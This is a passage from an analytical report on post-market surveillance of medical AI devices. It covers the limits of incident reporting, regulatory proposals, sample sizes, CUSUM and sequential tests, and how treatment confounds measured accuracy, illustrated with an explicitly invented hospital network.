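If an investigator picked one of the 2,625 deaths at random, there would be a 95% chance that the patient would have died anyway. Choosing more carefully helps only up to a point. Suppose 100 patients are treated late because the new version missed their deterioration. Fifty of them die, but 30 would have died even with prompt treatment, so the delay caused 20 deaths. All 50 records show a very sick patient, a late response and a death, so no investigation can establish which 20 deaths the update caused.

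A conscientious hospital could report all 50 deaths, since the device may have contributed to each. But a missing alert doesn't appear in patients' notes, so someone would first have to run the old version of the device on the same patients' data and compare the results.

Even if staff suspected the system in some cases, the number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how many patients the device was used on, how often they came to harm, and what share of those cases somebody reported. MAUDE contains only the final count. If staff reported one death per hundred, the bad update would raise the number of reports in the quarter from 25 to 26. If a news story about AI errors made staff slightly more alert and they reported 1.2 deaths per hundred, the number would rise to 30 with no change in the software. If another 20 hospitals of the same size bought the product, the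 number would double.

The maker could solve part of this problem, because software can log every patient it assesses. That makes patients easier to count than they would be for a device such as a surgical clamp. Counting the people harmed is harder. Article 88 of the European regulation requires a statistical test, which is an advance on the American rules, but the test counts only incidents that somebody has recognised. If nobody recognises the 125 extra deaths as incidents, the test will miss them. A registry avoids this difficulty because it records every patient and every death, whether or not anyone suspects the device.

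Some faults exist only across many cases, so no individual incident report would show them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out not to have it, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, since an 80% chance of disease implies a 20% chance of being healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated.

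Incident reports are still useful for detecting sudden, visible failures. The database contains only two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which hospital staff use to monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both cases, the system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, though neither patient suffered a severe outcome. We can't tell from two reports how often this happens, but even one would be enough for an engineer to start looking for the fault.

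### The dispute over new duties

In September 2025 the FDA asked for evidence on how to measure AI devices in real use. It wanted methods that hospitals or companies already used at scale, and it took comments until 1 December. It asked which measures people use, over what period, and what level of decline prompts a closer look. Its only question about clinical outcomes was how to incorporate them into model updates. The FDA described the request as a basis for discussion and proposed no new requirements.

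Manufacturers replied that the existing rules were enough. AdvaMed, the largest American device trade group, urged the FDA to use manufacturers' existing quality systems rather than build a separate framework for AI. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already collect device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, also favoured existing tools, but it counted mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices among them.

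This position has some merit, because a maker has the logs and the engineers to investigate a fault faster than a regulator can. A second set of rules might also add paperwork without producing new measurements. But the quality-system rules set no limit on how much accuracy a device may lose, and they don't require a maker to find out what happened to patients. They also depend on makers' compliance. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the problems that FDA inspectors have cited most often under the new regulation.

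In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association objects that the reporting form offers only malfunction, injury or death as options. It suggests adding fields for "algorithmic stability" and for differences between the training data and the patients a device is used on. It also wants standards for vendors, with performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users how the product is performing. Monitoring would range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk.

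New fields alone would achieve little, because a nurse who reports a missed alert cannot know whether the training data matched the hospital's patients. The maker might know, but only if it had already compared the two, and then it could report the result without waiting for an incident. The proposed duties on vendors would therefore do more than the new fields. They would also put most of the work on the companies that sell to the association's members, which is a reason to read the letter with some care. The argument is still sound, because many AI products are "black boxes" to the hospitals that buy them, and small rural hospitals may not have the staff to run their own checks.

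The American Hospital Association also wants the FDA to confirm that any new standards would not apply to decision-support software outside the legal definition of a device. It argues that hospitals often build such tools for a particular problem and may use them for only about six months. A heavy monitoring requirement makes little sense for a tool used so briefly. But some of this software stays in use for years, and the exemption would cover it too.

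Babic and colleagues propose something like a trend report. Every three months, the maker of an AI device would tell the FDA about any significant change to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. The maker would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how performance differs between groups of patients. These reports would not count deaths, but they would give the FDA a dated record of changes, much as Japan's notifications do for its regulator.

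It is uncertain whether the FDA has the legal power to impose such duties. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it needed. Congress also required the FDA to report on those powers within 90 days of the passage of the 2026 budget, a deadline that fell in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service described this requirement in June 2026 without mentioning a reply, so it is unclear whether the FDA delivered the report.

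### Accepting more uncertainty at approval

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers products that generate text, images or other content. Such a product can take almost any question as input and can give different answers to the same question, so no test before sale can cover everything it might do. According to MedTech Dive, the agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring after sale.

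*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the methods the FDA has in mind. A maker could test the device at intervals with a standard set of questions, have clinicians review a sample of its real outputs, or monitor its performance for signs of decline. The FDA also wants to know how a maker should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Repeating a fixed test would help, because the maker could run it as soon as the supplier released a new version and compare the scores.

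All three methods examine the device's outputs, however, and none requires anyone to find out what happened to the patients. A product that drafts sound advice will pass every test even if doctors gradually stop reading it. The proposal to accept less evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring afterward is reasonable for harms that monitoring can detect quickly, such as a sudden increase in invented drug doses. It is much harder to justify for delayed harms, because patients would bear the extra risk for the months or years it takes to find a problem, if anyone finds it at all.

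The FDA may not go through with the idea. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the agency's existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Lenz also identifies a gap in the quality-system rules that manufacturers want the FDA to rely on. After release, a design change triggers a new round of testing, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, whereas those for testing before sale probably fit existing processes. The FDA explicitly left the question of its powers open.

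The FDA also hasn't settled who would do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible, although hospitals, clinicians and insurers might have a role. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the agency to rely heavily on the companies for updates. In its October response to the FDA, the telehealth trade group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

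Formal rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the FDA's work on generative devices with its earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents several years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case and accepted the first PCCPs as early as 2020. Generative devices could follow the same course, with the first approvals setting the standard for monitoring before any guidance exists. The FDA has at least put AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

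### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also begun paying an outside body to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical devices, announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier at a conference in Las Vegas. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help design the method, but he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

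*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a short post by a physician (Yesil, 2026), reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, recruit members until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. ECRI will then publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. If the 12 months begin only when recruitment ends, the first full set of data will be ready in spring 2028.

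If hospitals share data on every use of a device, the project could count the patients it was used on, a number MAUDE lacks. Its value for detecting slow harm will depend on what ECRI measures. Yesil mentions drift in the algorithms and errors in fitting them into hospital systems, but not deaths or complications. With 12 months of data, ECRI could compare 90-day death rates for patients admitted in the first nine months, but it could not determine whether a mammography product was missing cancers that appear two years later. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better staff and equipment than the rest, where problems could be more common.

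An earlier national effort shows how long this kind of work can take. In 2016 the FDA funded a new coordinating centre, NESTcc, to make better use of real-world data on all kinds of medical devices. The centre didn't choose a partner for its active surveillance programme, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, until 2023. Active surveillance means searching routine data for safety problems instead of waiting for reports.

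ECRI also collects incident reports through a confidential network, which it has run since 1972 and extended to AI errors in August 2026. Its specialists investigate each report and follow up with the person who sent it, so they may obtain some of the details missing from MAUDE. The network also accepts reports about AI tools that are not legally devices. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for hospital safety and quality, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

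## How many patients it takes to see a small harm

Hospitals can count every patient's outcome instead of relying on incident reports, and compare death rates under different versions of a system. But death counts also vary by chance. In the invented network, the usual 2,500 deaths a quarter will vary between about 2,400 and 2,600 even if nothing has changed. A bad update that adds 12 deaths would be hidden by this variation, and one that adds 125 would raise the usual count to only slightly above that range.

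### Comparing two death rates

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of patients, n, that each group needs:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- **p₁ and p₂** are the two rates to tell apart, such as 10% under the old version and 11% under the new one.
- **p(1 − p)** measures how much outcomes vary by chance at a given rate.
- **a** sets the risk of a false alarm. A value of 1.96 gives 5% two-sided significance, which means that if the versions were equally good, the test would still report a difference 5% of the time, half of it in each direction.
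- **b** sets the statistical power, the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. A value of 0.84 gives 80%.

For a rise from 10% to 11%, (a + b)² is about 7.85, the two chance terms add up to 0.1879, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 14,750 patients. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Rise in 90-day deaths | Patients per group | Time at one hospital (5,000 a year) | Time in the network (100,000 a year) |
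|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 14,750 | 3 years | 2 months |
| 10% to 10.5% | 57,800 | nearly 12 years | 7 months |
| 10% to 10.2% | 356,000 | 71 years | 3.6 years |

The last row shows the harm after four bad updates, about 190 extra deaths a year across the network. All the times are for one group. To compare the periods before and after an update that raised the death rate to 10.5%, the network would need seven months of patients under each version, then 90 days of follow-up. However, each version is in use for only three months.

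Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes even more patients. A rise in a mammography product's missed cancers from 2.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 women is a 20% increase, twice the relative size of a rise from 10% to 11%. Yet detecting it takes about 215,000 women per group, because a group that large would have only 430 missed cancers at the old rate and 516 at the new one.

A loss of accuracy can be detected much sooner. If the old version of the alert model caught 90% of deteriorating patients and the new one catches 84%, about 490 deteriorating patients per group are enough to detect the drop. The network has that many in three weeks. But the hospitals must know which patients would have deteriorated, which is difficult once nurses are acting on the alerts.

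A test with 80% power misses one real harm in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more patients, and testing only for worsening takes about a fifth fewer. With the 25,000 patients each version covers, the standard two-sided test would miss a rise to 10.5% more than half the time. A maker could then truthfully report "no significant difference" for an update that was causing 125 extra deaths a quarter.

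### Comparing hospitals that have the system with hospitals that don't

The formula is valid only if patients' outcomes are independent of one another. They aren't when one group of hospitals uses a system and another doesn't, because patients at the same hospital share its staff, equipment and neighbourhood. For example, a hospital may have a high death rate because it serves an older population.

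The usual correction for clustering is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of people in each cluster, such as a hospital or a class, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. In the paper's example, clusters of 20 with an ICC of 0.05 almost double the required sample.

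Hospitals have far more than 20 patients, so even a tiny ICC matters. Suppose the ICC in the network is 0.001, which means the hospitals' true death rates typically differ from the 10% average by about one percentage point. With 5,000 patients per hospital, the design effect is about 6, so detecting a rise to 11% takes about 88,500 patients instead of 14,750, and ten hospitals admit only 50,000 a year.

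Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because more patients per hospital also means a larger design effect. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) covers studies with a fixed number of clusters that can each recruit more people. Such a study needs a minimum number of clusters per group, equal to the sample size per group in an ordinary trial multiplied by the ICC. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* (2022), a trial protocol, gives an example. An ordinary trial would have needed 139 people per group, and the ICC was 0.03, so the minimum was five intensive care units per group. The planners chose eight, which let them recruit fewer people in each.

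To detect a rise from 10% to 11% with 80% power, the invented network would need at least 15 hospitals per group. A rise to 10.5% would require at least 58. If the network gave the system to ten hospitals and withheld it from the other ten, it could not reach 80% power for either rise, however long it waited. With 20 hospitals per group, detecting the larger rise would take about 2,800 patients per hospital, or less than seven months of admissions.

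Comparing each hospital with its own past removes lasting differences between hospitals, and the numbers in the table are roughly right for that comparison. But it also mixes the effect of the update with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a bad flu season or a new admissions policy.

### Watching results as they arrive

No hospital would want to wait seven months before looking at the data. But an analyst who tests the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and after 20 tests the chance is about 25%. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) warn in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that even people who perform exactly as expected "will eventually look odd just by chance" if tested often enough, and the same is true of software.

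The CUSUM chart, which factories used long before hospitals did, allows continuous checking. It keeps a running total of the evidence that outcomes have got worse and raises an alarm when the total crosses a set limit. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to patients whose risks differ widely.

First, the analyst estimates each patient's risk of death, p, from facts known before treatment. The analyst also chooses R, the multiple of the odds of death that the chart should detect (the odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). The analyst then adds log[R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)] to the total for each patient who dies and log[1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative, for each who survives. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. The table shows this calculation for six invented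 patients on a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds.

| Patient | Expected risk of death | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | survives | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 30% | survives | −0.26 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 10% | dies | +0.60 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 30% | dies | +0.43 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 5% | survives | −0.05 | 1.39 |

Patient 2's death adds more to the total than patient 5's because it was less expected. Resetting the total to zero, as happens after patient 1, prevents a long run of good results from offsetting later deaths and hiding a decline.

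Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. With the limit at 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would raise an alarm after 215 patients on average. A cruder chart that added up observed minus expected deaths would take 485.

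The risk adjustment changed the conclusions about individual surgeons. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. Another signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing unusually badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones. In the invented network, the same adjustment should prevent a false alarm when emergency departments start sending home patients with mild pneumonia.

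The result therefore depends heavily on where the expected risks come from. If the network used its alert model's own predictions, an update that overestimated risk would make the death rate look better than expected. Similarly, Steiner and colleagues note that surgeons who judge the difficulty of their own cases can inflate the expected risk, even unintentionally, until their results always look better than expected. They also warn that a method that keeps re-estimating normal performance from recent patients may miss small, gradual changes. The safest choice is a separate risk model that nobody updates during the comparison, although it will slowly become out of date.

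A doubling of the odds is a very large change for slow harm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons whose patients' death rate rose from 10% to 12.5%. A hundred patients after the rise, only 12% of the charts were above the limit. When the researchers designed the chart for this smaller rise, 15% were.

Small numbers at each hospital make this worse. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* applied CUSUM charts to quality data from Bavarian hospitals, which averaged about 50 cases a year each. For one measure, the normal failure rate was 1.07%, so a typical hospital would have about one failure every two years. If the rate rose by a tenth, that hospital would have one extra failure about every 20 years.

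An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a maternity service in which 27 newborns had low Apgar scores, which are a quick measure of a baby's condition after birth, compared with about 17 expected at the normal rate. The chart signalled the increase, but the paper recommends checking the data for errors before looking for other explanations.

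### Sequential tests and vaccines

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the same patient scores as a CUSUM but lets the total fall below zero. The analyst concludes that the death rate has risen if the total reaches an upper limit, or stops and concludes that it hasn't if the total reaches a lower one. For a 5% risk of false alarm and 80% power, the limits are about 2.77 and −1.56.

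This test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether the latest update has raised the death rate from 10% to 10.5%. If the old rate is known exactly and the harm is real, the test needs about 14,000 patients on average to reach a decision. A single test at the end, with the same error rates, would need about 22,600. A CUSUM is better for permanent monitoring because a decline can begin at any time.

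Both methods require the analyst to choose the size of the harm in advance, and Wald's test is very sensitive to that choice. Researchers who monitor vaccines therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT), which compares "no increase" with whichever increase fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the test statistic as c × log(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ), where c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected.

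Suppose researchers plan to monitor a vaccine until they would normally expect 100 cases of some illness. The critical value for the test statistic is then 3.95. If they have seen 35 cases when they expected 20, the statistic is 4.59, so they raise an alarm. With 30 cases it would be 2.16, and they would keep monitoring. The critical value is higher than for a single test because it allows for repeated looks at the data.

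The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses this method on health records. According to *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, the project first used it to check a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, combining data from eight health plans every week. A monitor for medical AI could work in much the same way, but it would need a record of which patients the software assessed and which version assessed each one.

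Kulldorff and Silva point out that speed matters more in monitoring after approval than in a clinical trial, because people outside the monitored group are also using the product. They found that requiring at least three to six events before any alarm is a reasonable compromise. This prevents alarms based on one or two early events, and for many increases in risk it also shortens the average wait for an alarm, because the critical value can be lower.

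MaxSPRT works well for detecting large increases in rare events, which are what vaccine researchers usually worry about. Under the plan with 100 expected cases, it detects a doubling of the risk almost every time, on average by the point when about nine cases would have occurred at the normal rate. The smallest increase that Kulldorff and Silva tabulate is 50%. A rise in the death rate from 10% to 10.5% is a relative increase of 5%, and detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 6,000 expected deaths, or about 60,000 patients.

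### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals test whether these methods could have worked. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the years up to 1995. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and police caught him only because he forged a will badly.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied Wald's test to the Bristol and Shipman records in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003). At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, several years before the operations on infants ended. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors the researchers compared him with. The same test found nothing unusual about a team of heart surgeons in London.

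The twelve-year gap for Shipman is the more useful result for medical AI. Both analyses covered the same patients and the same crimes, so the gap came from the baseline. Even the earlier detection was possible only in theory, because nobody collected death rates for individual general practitioners at the time.

In a later pilot study, which Spiegelhalter and Best describe, researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts covering 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 general practitioners, and 12 crossed the alarm limit. Shipman was one of them. The other 11 were probably false alarms, because they had many patients who died in care homes, which would explain their high death rates. At that rate, about 320 of the roughly 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales would have come under suspicion.

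The researchers knew where to look, and the harm was extreme. By 1998 Shipman had signed about 224 more death certificates than expected for patients over 64 who died at home or in his practice. In the invented network, a bad update would cause 125 extra deaths a quarter, spread across 20 hospitals and 25,000 patients. Bristol and Shipman therefore show that a sequential test can find a large, concentrated harm if the right data exist, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find a rise of half a percentage point in the death rate.

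### The price of fewer false alarms

Raising the limit on a CUSUM chart reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table shows this trade-off for a chart that covers the whole network and is designed to detect a rise in the death rate from 10% to 10.5%. The figures come from a standard approximation and assume that the network's normal death rate is known exactly.

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the rise | Extra deaths among patients admitted in that time | False alarms a year from 1,000 such charts |
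|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 weeks | 70 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 15 weeks | 140 | 100 |
| 100 years | 23 weeks | 225 | 10 |
| 1,000 years | 32 weeks | 305 | 1 |

The 90-day follow-up adds about 13 weeks to every delay. A chart for one hospital that gives a false alarm every ten years would take much longer, about two years, to detect the same rise.

For a single chart, ten years between false alarms is probably acceptable. But a regulator that watches 1,000 devices with such charts would get about 100 false alarms a year. If ten of the devices are causing harm and the charts find them all, about nine alarms in ten are still false, and investigators may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

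Moving to the strictest row cuts false alarms to about one a year, but it adds 17 weeks of waiting and 165 deaths in each network with a harmful device. That is a surprisingly good tradeoff if each investigation takes months of work, but only a very large network can achieve it. Most devices cover fewer patients, so their delays would be several times longer.

England's health regulator has faced this problem on a larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could run about 200,000 CUSUM charts at once, one for each of about 1,200 patient groups at 160 hospital organisations. With so many charts, some false alarms are inevitable, so the designers aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, below 10%. This generally led to a threshold of about one in 1,000 for each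 chart, so they fixed the threshold at that level. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

Imperial College runs a similar system, whose alert threshold is set to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. They examined 154 that the regulator had asked hospitals to investigate between 2011 and 2013. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. They also found problems with how staff had coded patients' records in half of the cases.

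The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers who read the notes of two dozen very ill patients will often find something to improve, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts. The coding problems matter more for the arithmetic, because a calculated false-alarm rate covers only alarms caused by chance. Errors in records and gaps in the risk adjustment cause additional false alarms. If the network's true normal death rate were 10.2% and its chart assumed 10%, a chart designed to give one false alarm in ten years would give one about every 15 months.

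Investigation also takes time. The median wait between an alert and the letter to the hospital was 15 weeks, and the regulator then kept the case open for a median of 23 more. In those 38 weeks, the maker in the invented example would release two or three updates. The alerts were still useful at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital organisation that began triggering them in mid-2007. It repeatedly blamed the alerts on its coding, but an investigation that started in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

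### Four newer versions before the first result

With a one-year outcome, most of the delay comes from waiting for that year to pass. If the maker releases version 1 on 1 January, the last patients admitted under it arrive on 31 March, and their year ends on 31 March of the next year. By then the maker has released versions 2 to 5, and 100,000 patients have been admitted under them. If version 1 turns out to have been harmful, these later versions may contain the same fault.

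Vaccine monitoring has a similar but shorter lag. Kulldorff and Silva count events by the date each person received the product, so they can't know the total for a given date until the risk period ends. For many vaccine reactions, that period lasts days or weeks. An analyst can use partial results earlier by comparing how many patients from each version of the AI have died after the same length of time, but this helps only if the harm appears early.

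Frequent retraining can also remove the problem before the monitor detects it. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated a CUSUM that checked whether a model's predictions stayed well calibrated after the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes suddenly weakened. After a large change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller one, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the simulations, because retraining had often corrected the model first. This correction helps future patients, but the hospital may never learn that the earlier predictions were wrong, and patients' outcomes may not have recovered even if the predictions have.

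One version covers too few patients to reveal a small harm, but the analyst can pool several. Four versions in the network cover 100,000 patients. Comparing one year's versions with the next year's would detect a rise of about 0.4 percentage points with 80% power. If the analyst compared only two single versions, the rise would have to be about 0.75 percentage points to be detected with the same power.

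Pooling assumes that all the versions in a group affect patients in the same way. That is reasonable if one update introduced a fault and the later ones kept it. But if only one of the four versions is harmful and raises deaths to 10.5%, the average for the year rises by 0.125 points. The power to detect that rise is about 15%, compared with about 45% when that version is tested alone. A maker that reports only pooled results could therefore hide a harmful version without intending to.

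A test for trend makes better use of the data when harm builds up slowly. The analyst fits a line through the death rates of successive versions and checks whether it slopes upward, instead of comparing two groups. In the invented network, each bad update raises the death rate by about 0.05 percentage points, which adds 12 deaths a quarter. Detecting that increase by comparing two adjacent versions would take about six million patients per group, or 61 years of admissions for each. A trend test would reach 80% power after 12 versions, which would take three years plus the follow-up, but the updates would have caused almost 800 deaths by then.

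The trend test assumes that the harm grows in similar steps. If updates alternate between better and worse, the trend may stay flat while patients under every second version do badly. The test also assumes that nothing else is changing the death rate. A step of 0.05 points a quarter is about 0.2 points a year. An ageing population could easily raise the death rate by that much, and better treatment could cancel out a rise of that size. Risk adjustment removes only the part of such changes that the records capture.

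One check is to fit the same line for patients at the same hospitals whom the software never assessed. If their death rate is rising just as fast, the updates are probably not the cause. Another check is possible if the 20 hospitals install an update on different dates. If deaths rise at each hospital after it installs the update, the rise is much harder to attribute to flu or an ageing population.

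## Why measured accuracy misleads when clinicians act on predictions

Nurses who act on alerts prevent some of the deteriorations that the model predicted, which distorts its measured accuracy. This complicates monitoring in the invented network, where accuracy is the obvious thing to track because a loss of accuracy would show up long before the extra deaths it causes.

### Correct warnings that count as false alarms

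Suppose a model assesses ten patients and raises an alert for five. Without treatment, four of those five would deteriorate, and so would one of the other five. Staff treat all five patients with alerts, and the treatment works for three of the four who would otherwise have deteriorated.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate without treatment | Deteriorate after staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
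| Alert | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No alert | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Without treatment, 80% of the alerts would have come true. In the hospital's records only 20% did, the same rate as among patients without an alert, so the alerts appear to carry no information. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Although the model is the same and has helped three people, its AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

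This is confounding by treatment, and it also works in reverse. If the hospital cuts its night team and the treatment comes too late to help anyone, the AUC goes back up to 0.8.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Treatment can also make a harmful model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to use palliative radiotherapy less often because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help more.

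Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When everyone had radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours were alive after six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group are still alive at six months, but only 20 of the fast group are. Twenty more patients have died, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

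Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
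| Everybody | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The ten-patient example belongs in the top row of the table and the radiotherapy example in the bottom row. In the researchers' numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. The researchers suggest using the table to judge real systems, which seems optimistic because few hospitals treated everybody or nobody before they had a model. The table also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. But it shows that nobody can interpret a change in AUC without knowing how treatment changed.

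Calibration is more informative, at least for a model that nobody updates. In the same simple setting, the researchers prove that a model calibrated before release stays calibrated afterward only if using it does not change outcomes. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% did. When outcomes are worse than a fixed model predicted, either the model's use is doing harm or something else has changed, such as the mix of patients. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart makes the same comparison of observed with expected deaths.

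Retraining removes this evidence. If the centre refits its model to the new records, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% of them will survive. The model will then be perfectly calibrated, even though the centre is still withholding a treatment that works.

### What the next version learns

Retraining can also undo a model's benefits. Suppose certain patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating, or 10% if treated promptly. Version 1 of the network's alert model correctly predicts 40%, which is above the 20% threshold, so nurses get an alert and treat these patients, and only 10% deteriorate. Version 2 learns from those records, predicts 10% and raises no alert, so 40% deteriorate. Version 3 learns from Version 2's records and predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats, with every second version raising no alert for these patients.

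A release test might not stop version 2. If the maker tests both versions on recent records from the same hospitals, version 2 will look accurate because it predicts a 10% risk and 10% of the patients deteriorated, while version 1 will appear to overestimate the risk fourfold. Comparing the new version with the original protects against a slow loss of accuracy, but here it would favour version 2, which is about to do harm.

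Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). They assume that doctors intervene more when the predicted risk is higher, and that each new version learns only from patients treated under the previous one. Under these assumptions, the higher the risk one version predicts for a given patient, the lower the risk the next version predicts. If doctors respond strongly enough to small changes in the prediction, successive predictions end up alternating between two values, as in the example.

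If doctors respond more gently, the predictions settle, but not necessarily at a level that is good for patients. Say the untreated risk is 40%, and treatment removes half a percentage point of risk for each point predicted. Version 1 predicts 40%, so doctors bring the risk down to 20%. Version 2 predicts 20%, so doctors do less, and the risk is 30%. Later versions predict 30%, then 25%, and eventually about 27%. By then the model accurately predicts the result of its own use, but 27% of patients deteriorate, compared with 20% under version 1, which was less accurate.

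Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting a model can produce worse measured performance once doctors act on the predictions, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. They discuss modelling the treatment explicitly, controlling how doctors respond to each score, and keeping a holdout group of patients whose doctors don't see a prediction. They called the FDA's 2019 proposal for updating models under performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed" because of the problems with naive updating. Their proofs assume an analyst who ignores all earlier data. A careful manufacturer would keep the original records and might notice the predictions swinging back and forth, but it would still have to work out whether treatment or a change in the patients caused the swings.

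Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of the problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the method in detail. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. They changed the record from "died" to "survived" for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, as if a doctor had acted on the warning and saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records.

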